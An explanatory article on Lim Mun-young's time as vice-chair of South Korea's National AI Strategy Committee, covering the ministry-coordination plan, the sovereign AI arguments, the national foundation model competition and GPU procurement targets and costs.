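# Lim Mun-young and South Korea's national AI strategy

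## Who is Lim Mun-young, and how did the national AI committee work under Lim?

Lim Mun-young (임문영, also spelled Lim Moon-young or Im Moon-young) is a South Korean politician who ran the daily work of the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) from September 2025 to May 2026. The committee coordinates AI policy across ministries. President Lee Jae-myung chairs it, and Lim was its full-time vice-chair (상근부위원장). Since June 2026 he has represented Gwangsan-eul, a district of the south-western city of Gwangju, in the National Assembly as a member of the governing Democratic Party.

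The Lee government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. To get there, Lim has publicly argued for sovereign AI, state-backed computing power, light regulation while the industry is young, and a share of the benefits for everyone. Sovereign AI means a country's ability to build, run and control AI without needing a foreign supplier's consent. In an interview of 29 December 2025, which appeared in English as AJP's *Korea confident in AI sovereignty* (2026), Lim described its core as "choice and control" and denied that it meant using only domestic products. Much of the policy concerns foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and can be adapted by developers to many uses. The government runs a competition to fund Korean ones. The abbreviations GPU and AX appear constantly in Korean AI policy. GPUs are the chips that do most of the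 training and running of large models, and AX, for "AI transformation", means bringing AI into industries and public services.

### Career

Lim comes from Gwangju and studied political science at Yonsei University in Seoul. He worked in the first generation of Korean online services, at Korea PC Telecom, which ran the dial-up network Hitel, and at the internet firm Nowcom. According to The Asia Business Daily's *[6.3 Election] Lim Munyoung Wins Gwangsan B... AI Expert Enters National Assembly*, he later advised Lee Jae-myung when Lee was mayor of Seongnam, governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, and a presidential candidate, and helped design Lee's digital and AI policies. Lim was Gyeonggi's director of future growth policy, a post that Herald Business also lists. By the time he became vice-chair, he headed an organisation called Future Transition (미래전환).

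### From advisory body to statutory committee

Lee inherited a National AI Committee from the government of Yoon Suk-yeol, with 45 members, one vice-chair and a mostly advisory role. During the presidential campaign Lee had promised to strengthen it and lead AI policy personally, and a presidential decree of 4 September 2025 replaced it with the current committee. The law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two. Membership rose to 50 and the number of vice-chairs to three, with the private-sector vice-chair now working full time. The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined. The committee also gained the power to coordinate ministries' AI policies and projects, and to check whether ministries carry them out.

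The committee was inaugurated and held its first plenary meeting on 8 September 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* reported 34 private experts in eight subcommittees. Eight days later, the same newspaper reported 33, plus 52 other subcommittee members. Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Kim Yun-young Appointed to National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberative Body* (2025) lists the subcommittees' fields as industrial AX (AI transformation), public-sector AX, data, technological innovation, scientific talent, society, defence and security, and international cooperation.

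The committee was first based on a decree, which a president can issue or withdraw without parliament. In January 2026 the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, came into force and made the committee a statutory body. Lim had told AJP that the change would make its work more stable.

Lim was one of three people at the top of AI policy, and judging what he could do requires knowing how they divided the work. Ha Jung-woo, who had come from the internet company Naver's cloud business, was the senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning. The columnist 정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다 [정종오의 질문과답]* notes that Ha's job also covers scientific research, population, and climate and energy. Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, ran the ministry that does more of the AI work than any other.

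Lim had no ministry under him. Ha, not Lim, chaired the council of chief AI officers, the vice-ministers responsible for AI in their own ministries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*. The council would monitor and evaluate each ministry's work. A full-time vice-chair in this position can set the agenda and convene people, but needs another way to make a ministry deliver.

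### The funnel strategy

Lim's answer was what he called a "funnel strategy". He described it in the December interview and again on 9 March 2026, in The Financial News' *The key task for becoming a Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee gives each ministry a task, with a responsible official and a deadline, and the ministry sends its results back to the committee. Lim argued that this structure forces ministries to cooperate because their results end up in one place. The council of chief AI officers checks progress. The results then count in the Office for Government Policy Coordination's performance evaluation of ministries, and Lim said they would also affect budgets.

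The last step matters most, because ministries have always been able to agree to a deadline and miss it. The funnel changes that only if they face consequences for missing it.

The tasks come from the AI Action Plan, the government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The committee promised the plan for November 2025 and, after about a hundred meetings, had a draft by then. It spent the winter briefing about 330 organisations and taking public comments, then approved the plan at its second plenary meeting on 25 February 2026. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026), the final text, contains 99 tasks divided into 326 policy recommendations. A recommendation typically names a ministry, what it must produce, and the quarter it is due.

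| | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and ICT | 121 |
| Ministry of Education | 32 |
| Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources | 31 |
| Ministry of the Interior and Safety | 25 |
| Ministry of National Defense | 23 |
| National AI Strategy Committee itself | 9 |
| *Due in the first quarter of 2026* | 81 |
| *Due in the rest of 2026* | 185 |
| *Due in 2027 or later* | 60 |

More than four-fifths of the recommendations are due before the end of 2026. A quarter were due within five weeks of the plan's approval, which makes sense only if the ministries had already started acting on the draft.

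Task 9, for example, deals with cybersecurity. Hackers have broken into Korean companies that hold official security certificates, and many victims keep quiet because reporting a breach can bring bad publicity and a fine of up to 100 billion won. Task 9 proposes coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which the United States and the European Union already use. Outside "white-hat" hackers may legally look for flaws in a company's systems and report them, and the company repairs them before the details become public.

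The committee first had to draw up a roadmap for the scheme by the end of March 2026. By the end of 2026, the science ministry and the National Intelligence Service must run a pilot with participating companies and public agencies, and use the roadmap to write guidelines and designate a body to manage disclosures. Changes to the law are due in 2027, and the justice and culture ministries are among those told to cooperate. Other agencies, including the budget ministry and the procurement service, are to work out rewards for organisations that join, such as better marks in security certification and lower fines after a breach.

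This is much more concrete than government strategies usually are. It differs from Lim's description in one respect: the recommendations under task 9 list institutions and quarters, but no individual officials. The committee also had to check on its own work, since it wrote the roadmap.

Ministries assessed their own progress in April 2026, and the subcommittees' experts then reviewed it. By September, the committee's account of the year listed a standing arrangement for security flaws alongside the Action Plan, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*. That suggests the roadmap exists, but not that it met its March deadline. Ministries have not yet faced the intended penalty. AI indicators are part of the government's evaluation plan for 2026, so any effect on a ministry's marks has to wait until the end of the year.

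### What the ministries delivered

The committee published its first review of the whole plan on 14 May 2026, two days after Lim left. It found 288 of the 326 recommendations on course and 38 in need of improvement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026) ("Baek Kyun" is a machine-translation error for Bae Kyung-hoon). The review drew on self-assessments by 31 lead ministries and agencies and on the experts' checks. For the 38 recommendations that needed improvement, ministries added missing detail and arranged to work together where several of them shared a job. They also agreed that they still needed to secure funding for the following year.

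Ministries reported that 88 per cent of the plan was "on course", which is a much weaker claim than "finished". Most of the recommendations were not due yet, and the ministries had every reason to rate their own work generously. The figure is better evidence that the reporting system worked than that the policies did.

The committee's first-anniversary report, on 8 September 2026, focused on a change of direction. *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026) reports that Ha, by then Lim's successor, called the past year a time of laying foundations and promised results that people would notice, for instance in how they deal with petitions and taxes. Ha also planned to organise the committee around projects with a clear end product instead of around its subcommittees. It would start with three "mega projects" and seven smaller "SEED" projects while continuing to update the Action Plan.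 In the question-and-answer session covered by *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요* (안, 2026), Ha gave no count of finished recommendations to compare with the figures from May.

In March Lim told The Financial News that the plan's results would be reported to the president and the public at the end of 2026, through the cabinet and the committee. As of 5 December there is no sign of that report, though the deadline has not passed. It was not among the three items the committee approved at its third plenary meeting on 6 November: a framework for AI legislation, a set of seven new task forces and a system for sharing data across government.

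That November meeting also produced the most pointed criticism of the committee's power. Cho Jun-hee, who heads the software industry association KOSA, noted that some of the new task forces would deliver their proposals in March 2027, after that year's budget was final. Cho complained that budgets come early every year and the plans come later, according to *데이터만 모으면 되나"…국가AI전략위서 AI 정책 실행력 도마에* (김, 2026). Ha replied that the committee would link the task forces to ministries' existing projects and money, and that new budget lines were a longer-term matter.

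Cho's objection concerns the weakest point of the process. If a plan arrives after the money has gone out, the threat to a ministry's budget comes a year late. The committee does have real influence over budgets, but only over new research spending. In May 2026 its steering committee, which meets every two weeks, was already helping ministries plan new research projects for 2027 and looking for overlaps between them. It had not yet extended this work to other kinds of project, but was about to.

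The rest of the discussion on 6 November suggested that ministries still respond better to incentives than to instructions. Kim reported that agencies feared being blamed if something went wrong with data they had shared. The finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, proposed that the government's budget favour agencies that share data. Bae asked for ministers and vice-ministers to take part in the task forces' work, or at least hear the results, so that the results would not stay among junior officials.

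A month earlier, Lee Hae-min, Ha's successor in the president's office, had said at a meeting of the council of chief AI officers that barriers between ministries slow down good policies (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*). It was only the council's fifth meeting since the decree of September 2025 created it, which is few for a body meant to oversee the whole plan.

### Resignation, election and succession

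The Democratic Party announced Lim as its candidate for Gwangsan-eul on 6 May 2026. The seat was open because its holder, Min Hyung-bae, was running for mayor of the newly merged Jeonnam-Gwangju. The party leadership chose Lim through a "strategic nomination". Lim left the committee on 12 May, eleven weeks after it approved the Action Plan and before the first results came in.

He won the by-election on 3 June with 62.85% of the vote. Bae Su-jin of the Rebuilding Korea Party came second with 16.24%, and An Tae-uk of the conservative People Power Party third with 7.96%, according to The Asia Business Daily. Lim had campaigned on bringing AI, chip and self-driving-car businesses to Gwangju. But the district is a traditional Democratic stronghold, as The Asia Business Daily's *[Issue] From Pro-Myung AI Advisor to Progressives and Independents* noted before the vote, so the result is weak evidence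 of what voters thought of his AI policy. His first bill, in August, was about placing young AI specialists in factories.

On 14 May the committee announced that Bae would serve as full-time vice-chair alongside his ministerial post. He chaired a steering committee meeting the same day, and DigitalToday reported that the fortnightly meetings and quarterly reviews would continue. Ha had also left office to run in a by-election, so only Bae remained of the three people who had led AI policy. The arrangement kept the committee running but made it somewhat less independent, because the minister responsible for 121 of the 326 recommendations now led the body that checked them.

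The Korean press called this period a four-month leadership gap. Counted from Lim's departure, it lasted about three and a half months, and Bae was formally in post for nearly all of it. Still, 박 (2026), in *[ET톡] 국가인공지능'성과'위원회* argued that AI policy had lost momentum just as American and Chinese developers were speeding up, with Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. At least one of the committee's deadlines fell in those months. Under task 8 of the Action Plan, it had until the end of June to give the ministries a scheme for dividing work between the government's chief technology, AI and data officers.

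Ha took over as full-time vice-chair on 31 August 2026 and largely accepted the criticism. Ha told reporters that day that urgent matters had not moved on time during the gap, although the committee's support office had kept carrying out existing plans. Asked what real authority the committee had, Ha pointed to its evaluation of ministries and review of their budgets, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "전략 넘어 성과"…취임 첫날 실행 시동*. Lim had counted on the same two powers.

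## Why does Lim say South Korea needs its own AI models?

Lim's main argument is about dependence on foreign suppliers. He made it in the December 2025 interview with AJP, which published it in machine translation, so the exact wording is uncertain. The reasoning is clear enough:

1. A country with no AI technology of its own is exposed if foreign companies raise their prices or cut off supply.
2. Sovereignty, in Lim's sense of "choice and control", leaves room for foreign products.
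3. South Korea should therefore maintain its own models, and use foreign ones where they serve it better.

This is a fairly modest claim, because Korean models only have to be good enough for Korea to fall back on, or to give it some bargaining power when a supplier raises prices. They don't have to beat American models. Lim did not say how good they need to be, and much of the later argument about the policy depends on that.

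In the same interview, Lim also hoped Korea would build an independent "third zone" between American and Chinese dominance, since it is one of the few countries with its own semiconductors, software, services and data. In March 2026 he told The Financial News that becoming a top-three AI power would mean having Korean companies comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic. He wanted them to outgrow the country's flagship exporters in chips, steel, ships and cars. He named Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage as promising examples, though only Upstage develops foundation models and the other two design chips.

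The supply argument doesn't support either ambition. A country can protect itself against a cut-off with a decent model that never earns anything abroad. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, also makes the third zone look doubtful. It concludes that almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. It describes South Korea as strong in particular areas and heavily dependent on other countries for the rest. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means working out where a country depends on others and then spreading the risk across several suppliers and partners. Lim's "choice and control" is close to this, but his third zone goes much further.

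### Does the fighter-jet comparison work?

Lim compared AI to national defence, saying that Korea buys fighter jets from the United States but operates them itself. How well the comparison fits depends on how Korea gets its AI models.

When a Korean company uses a foreign model over the internet, the model runs on the supplier's computers and the company receives only the answers. Korea does not operate the model, and if the supplier withdraws it, the company has no copy to run.

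The comparison works best for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. A Korean ministry can keep a copy on its own servers, adapt it to Korean law and go on using it whatever the developer later decides. The ministry would still depend on the developer for upgrades, though. The United States can't easily take back a jet parked at a Korean air base, but it can withhold parts and new software. Similarly, the developer of an open model can stop publishing new versions. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon warned in July 2026 that China might eventually close its models, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*.

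Training a model at home is more like building the jet. Korea then controls the training data and can make the next version itself, though it still needs foreign parts. The Korean teams train their models on American-designed chips, just as Korea's KF-21 fighter flies on American-designed engines.

So Lim's comparison is a better argument for running foreign open-weight models in Korea than for training new ones. His conclusion also depends on assuming that good open models may stop appearing, or that a country that never builds models will lose the ability to build them. Both assumptions are plausible, but the comparison with jets isn't evidence for either.

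Yun Ki-young, who teaches futures studies at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, suggested energy as a more useful comparison in *독자 AI 생태계를 어떻게 마련할 것인가?* (2025). Korea imports more than 90 per cent of its energy. Yun argued that energy sovereignty for such a country means being able to get enough energy at a reasonable price when needed. On that view, a domestic AI model is one of several sources the country would use.

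### The export controls of June 2026

Less than six months after the interview, a foreign supplier did cut Korea off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). 유 reported in *美가 끊자 흔들린 AI 생태계···다시 불붙은 '소버린 AI'* (2026) that the department cited security and barred all foreigners from the models.

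A science ministry official told The Asia Business Daily for *[Global AI Battleground Korea] ④Urgent Need for K-AI* that some people had doubted the government's model project because good foreign models were already available, but that the mood had become more positive after the controls. In the same article, Lee Jinwon, chief technology officer of HyperAccel, expected access to return soon but worried that Washington could reimpose controls at any time.

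Lim was right that a supplier can suddenly cut off Korean users, and being an American ally gave Korea no protection. He had talked about foreign companies doing this, but in this case a government gave the order and Anthropic had to obey. That is worse for Korea, because no contract with Anthropic could have prevented it. Ha Jung-woo, Lim's successor on the committee, expects more controls as models get better at hacking.

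The episode is much weaker evidence that Korea must train its own models. The controls lasted 19 days and covered two models from one company. They had no effect on open-weight models that Koreans had already downloaded, and they provide no evidence about price rises. Korean models could not have filled the gap either, since the teams in the government's project were still working on their next versions in June. Switching to another American model would have been more useful to a company that lost Mythos 5.

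In *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, Im (2026) concluded more narrowly that Korea must secure control over core areas such as defence and finance. This is a smaller task than matching Anthropic and is closer to what Lim's supply argument requires.

### The independent foundation model project

The government is trying to produce Korean models through the independent foundation model project (독자 AI 파운데이션 모델, or "Dokpamo"). Lim did not mention the project in either interview. The science ministry launched it in June 2025 and chose the first teams in August, a month before Lim took office. The ministry also set the scoring and decided which teams to eliminate. Lim's committee was involved in planning. The AI Action Plan, which it published with the ministry, makes securing AI models one of twelve strategic areas.

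The project is a knockout competition that began with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The target is a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

The state provides data and computing power. NC AI's team, for example, received data from the National Information Society Agency and GPUs from the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, according to ETRI, a state-funded research institute that was on the team. By July 2026 each team's support was equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 GPUs. The ministry raised this to about 1,000 per team for the third round. Renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won (27 million dollars), as 안 reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*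 (2026).

In the first evaluation, in January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI's score was too low. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to advance, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent because the part that processed images used weights from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself and had chosen a proven outside component for good engineering reasons.

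The ministry let teams borrow published designs, as developers routinely do, but required them to start with blank weights and train them themselves, which developers call building "from scratch". This is a sensible test of whether a team can build a model, but a poor test of the supply risk Lim describes, because Alibaba can't switch off weights that Naver has already downloaded. Naver would have needed Alibaba only for a better version.

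The ministry then held an extra selection and added the startup Motif Technologies in February 2026. The longer timetable delayed the choice of the final two teams from December 2026 to February 2027.

*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) describes how the second evaluation, held in August 2026, was scored. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100. Of these, 25 came from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and practical work. The other 15 came from Korean tests of mathematics, safety, Korean language ability and other areas. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points for each team's technology, results and likely impact, and also checked that the models met a minimum standard of independence. Users awarded the last 25 points, with 15 coming from 49 heads of AI startups and 10 from 185 members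 of the public.

The ministry at first named only the three teams that advanced. It released the full results on 27 August after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The index scores come from *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026).

| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
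|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, which came last overall even though its model was the most capable as measured by the benchmarks. Its ten-point lead over Upstage on the index counted for only about 2.5 points in the final total. Motif scored 4 points higher than third-placed LG on the benchmarks, but 2.4 points lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with the users.

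Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that Motif's model was less usable than the others and that the public panel had not changed the outcome. Because some suspected that models had been tuned to the test, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation. Motif appealed, and the ministry dismissed the appeal in September.

The teams had agreed to the scoring beforehand, so Motif had little reason to object to the procedure. The weighting is still odd for a project whose official target is performance relative to the world's best models. It makes more sense if the aim is a model that Korean companies will use, which is how the ministry defended it.

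LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third round, which began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January 2027. The ministry expects to finish its evaluation in mid-February, choose two teams and support them for a fourth period, according to ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* (2026).

### How far behind are the Korean models?

The August results compare the Korean teams with one another. Motif's score of 47 would meet the 95 per cent target on that index only if the world's best model scored no more than about 49. Upstage's 37, the highest score among the remaining teams, would meet it only if the best model scored no more than about 39.

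The ministry said Motif had come close to the leading companies on difficult coding and agent tests, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks. But officials clearly don't think Korean models in general are near the front. Bae said in July that a model comparable to Mythos would take about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin GPUs, which is at least 13 times as many chips as any team then had, and the new ones are more powerful. In October Ryu called it unrealistic to try to compete equally with the richest American companies. Ryu thought that with far more money, Korea could aim for something close to the best Chinese open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. That implies the current models are behind the Chinese ones too.

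The August scores also can't be compared with those of models tested since October 2026, when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index.

### Why not use American or Chinese models?

Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who supports the project, thinks most criticism of it comes down to the question of why South Korea needs its own AI models. American models perform better, and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. ChatGPT alone had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April 2026, as Lee noted in *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (2026).

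President Lee Jae-myung had answered the critics in June 2025 by saying they might as well argue that Korea needn't farm because Vietnam has plenty of rice, according to Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025). His comparison explains why a country might pay to preserve a skill. But Koreans can live on Korean rice, whereas a software company gets much less out of a model that can't do the work. Yun made a similar point in 2025, saying that patriotism alone won't persuade people to use a model that performs worse and costs more.

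Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued for open models in a column for 헤럴드경제. Koreans can run them locally without sending data abroad, which in Hickok's view removes most of the national security argument. Hickok would rather the money went to small models specialised in Korean language, culture and law, more efficient computing, and better methods of testing AI.

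Ha rejected the idea that foreign open models are enough. In the interview *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"* (최 and 안, 2026), Ha said that a gap in access to the best AI would become a gap in almost every industry. This argument only works if Korea's models are better than the ones it could download, and Ryu's target is to come close to the best Chinese open models. Even if Korea succeeds, it will have paid for something roughly as good as what is already free. It would also have protection in case China stops publishing its models, and engineers who know how to build the next one. Those benefits may well be worth paying for, but they are different from the one Ha described.

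The price of this insurance has gone up a lot. The state had put about 200 billion won (roughly 135 million dollars) into the project by September 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). Hickok's column converts the same sum to 73.5 billion dollars, which is more than 500 times too much. The government now also plans a separate "frontier AI" project with 4.7 trillion won of public investment, over twenty times as much as it had put into the first. About 3.9 trillion would go on GPUs and 800 billion on training data, and companies would have to match the state's money, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

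In parliament, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, including private money, and worried that one group would gain a monopoly. Bae replied that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the two winners of the current project, but had chosen an open call instead to avoid favouritism, as 서 reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (2026).

The competition splits computing power among several teams, each training its own large model. Critics of this duplicated effort have largely prevailed in the new project. Ryu said the companies and experts the ministry consulted had agreed that Korea could keep up only by concentrating its resources. The argument for the competition is that it kept several teams building models and gave a latecomer like Motif a chance.

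Under the plan, the two projects may also overlap. A briefing by Ryu on 2 October left reporters unsure whether the old project would survive, and the ministry clarified that night that both will go ahead. The old project is to spread models through industry, while the new one is to develop frontier models. The new project is open to companies outside the competition between LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and the ministry hasn't decided what advantage, if any, the competition's two winners should have in it.

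In August Ha questioned whether the competition's method was still a valid way to close the gap, and in September told 안 that both evaluations had been disappointing in some respects. Ha wants the ministry and the committee's experts to improve the scoring and the way the project runs. Bae has also doubted whether the project's early rules still suit a field that changes every three to six months.

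The ministry has responded with a "moving target", adjusting its criteria in each round as the technology changes. This should stop teams from optimising for last year's tests, but it also makes planning harder for them. In early October, a month into the third round, the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three teams. Ryu said the ministry would ask each company to confirm in writing that it had understood the criteria.

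## Where would the chips, the power and the industrial users come from?

Training a Korean model takes a lot of GPUs, and South Korea buys most of them from one American company, Nvidia. Lim told AJP in December 2025 that when the committee started, people doubted that Korea could compete with big technology companies or that sovereign AI was feasible at all. He said a plan to secure 260,000 GPUs had made both policymakers and the public more confident as it took shape.

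He may well be right about the mood, but the confidence came before the chips arrived. Researchers received the first GPUs from the state's new purchases in February 2026, and most of the 260,000 GPUs still have no delivery date.

### What do the GPU targets count?

Korean announcements use three GPU figures, each included in the next. The National AI Computing Center, under construction at Haenam in the far south-west, is due to have 15,000 GPUs by 2028. These count towards the 50,000 that the state wants to secure for the country, which in turn count towards the 260,000 that the government announced with Nvidia in October 2025, around the APEC summit.

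The science ministry described the 50,000 figure as a national total at the center's groundbreaking in August 2026, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026), though some reports give it as the center's own target for 2030. The ministry has since told parliament that it aims to reach 50,000 by 2028.

| | Who buys | Who may use them | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 at the computing center | A joint company of the state and a Samsung SDS consortium | Companies, universities, researchers and government, in shares not yet decided | None in place; construction began in August |
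| About 35,000 bought directly by the state | The science ministry, mostly through cloud companies | Researchers, companies, government projects and the model teams | 13,100 in use in October |
| 210,000 private | Naver (60,000), Samsung, SK Telecom and Hyundai Motor (50,000 each) | Whoever the buyers choose | No public count |

Private companies plan to buy 81 per cent of the chips, but they have no agreement with the government to do so. The ministry admitted this to the opposition lawmaker Choi Hyung-du, as 한 reported in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (2026). It had added up plans that the companies had announced. SK Telecom expects to introduce services in stages from 2029, Samsung will buy its chips over several years, and Hyundai has yet to work out the details. The ministry gave no yearly figures, saying they were undecided or trade secrets.

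The state's own purchases are much more certain, though official statements have counted chips as "secured" once they were ordered. In October the ministry counted about 35,000 GPUs as secured. The actual number was about 32,000, because the ministry had converted newer models that had not yet arrived into the equivalent number of Nvidia B200s. Of the actual chips, 13,100 were in use and 8,500 were for a national supercomputer still being set up. Only 2,608 of the 9,704 ordered in 2026 had arrived by 8 October.

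On 13 November, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the state had so far directly bought the equivalent of about 21,000 B200 chips, with another 14,000 due by early 2027 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*). Two weeks later, Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) reported that the first of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems had reached Korea. It counted the 2026 order as equivalent to about 19,000 B200s, nearly twice the number of chips in the contract. Converting the figures this way is reasonable because newer chips do more work, but it makes the official totals hard to compare.

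The chips have also been slow to come into use. The government has about 10,000 of the 13,100 to hand out. It gave them first to companies, universities and research institutes, then in April to national AI projects and in August to the independent foundation model project. According to DigitalToday, a project can keep its allocation for up to 12 months, and companies pay 5 to 10 per cent of the market price. Average use rose from 26.8 per cent in March to 51.5 per cent in September. The ministry says even skilled users manage only 50 to 60 per cent, so the September figure is respectable by that standard. But allocation came about six months after the contract, and use took another five months to reach that level, which is a long time for hardware that dates so quickly.

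Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the ministry called an emergency meeting the next morning. Nvidia assured the ministry that the 260,000 GPUs were the company's commitment rather than Huang's own, as 안 reported in *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"* (2026). The supply seems safe, but a plan that Lim credits with making sovereign AI believable depends on one foreign supplier, the kind of exposure that worried him about AI models.

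### Who controls the computing center?

The government first wanted to cap private ownership of the center at 49 per cent and have half of its chips be Korean. Two rounds of bidding in 2025 attracted no bids. It then let the private share rise above 70 per cent and dropped the rule on Korean chips. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, made the only bid that October. Its other members are Naver Cloud, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and KT.

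The joint company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), starts with 400 billion won (about 270 million dollars) of capital. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* reports that 116 billion won is public and 284 billion private, so the private side holds 71 per cent. KOACC is to raise the rest of the center's 2.5 trillion won cost.

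Bae explained in July 2025 that AI data centers had to be competitive on price and that the government would give companies as much autonomy as possible, according to Financial News' *Baekyeonghun Minister, "AI Data Center Must Secure Price Competitiveness"* (2025). At the groundbreaking, officials added that a joint company could adjust more easily to changes in demand. These are good commercial reasons, and there would probably be no center under the original terms. Officials no longer treat even the 15,000 as fixed, and they have not chosen a chip.

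The change in ownership weakens the state's control of the center but gives no foreign company a say, because KOACC's owners are Korean. The ministry now has to negotiate with KOACC over how much capacity goes to public users, whereas a majority owner could have insisted. The ministry has some leverage as a customer, because it is considering giving the center priority in government AI projects to secure early demand. But the state may then carry part of the commercial risk with only a minority of the shares.

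Dropping the chip rule matters more for sovereignty. In a center with 15,000 chips, the rule would have given Korean designers an order for about 7,500. A domestic order that large would have helped firms such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI prove their products. But forcing model developers to use chips that did not suit their software could have left half the center idle.

The government is now trying to create demand elsewhere. It plans to run civil servants' AI assistants on Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, and compare their performance and cost with GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. This is a sensible place to start because answering civil servants' questions is less demanding than training a large model, and the comparison should show whether the chips are worth buying without a quota.

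### How much is the state spending?

The state's GPU purchases already cost more than the center will.

| Budget | Money (won) | GPUs | Average per GPU (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.46 trillion | about 13,000 | 112 million |
| 2026 | 2.08 trillion | 9,704 | 214 million |
| 2027 (proposed) | 3.85 trillion | 10,000 | 385 million |

The 2025 figures come from the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), and the others from the data Choi obtained. The averages are the contract totals divided by the number of GPUs, so they include installation and operation as well as the chips. Even so, the state is paying over three times as much per GPU as it did two years earlier. The newer chips are more powerful, so a target that counts chips is an increasingly poor measure of what the country is buying.

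President Lee's 2026 budget proposed about 10 trillion won for AI, so GPUs made up roughly a fifth. The state also invests through funds. The National Growth Fund, which is meant to put 150 trillion won of public and private money into strategic industries over five years, approved the equity investment in KOACC. A newer fund will save extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom and spend it on young people, the regions and advanced industry, according to KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026).

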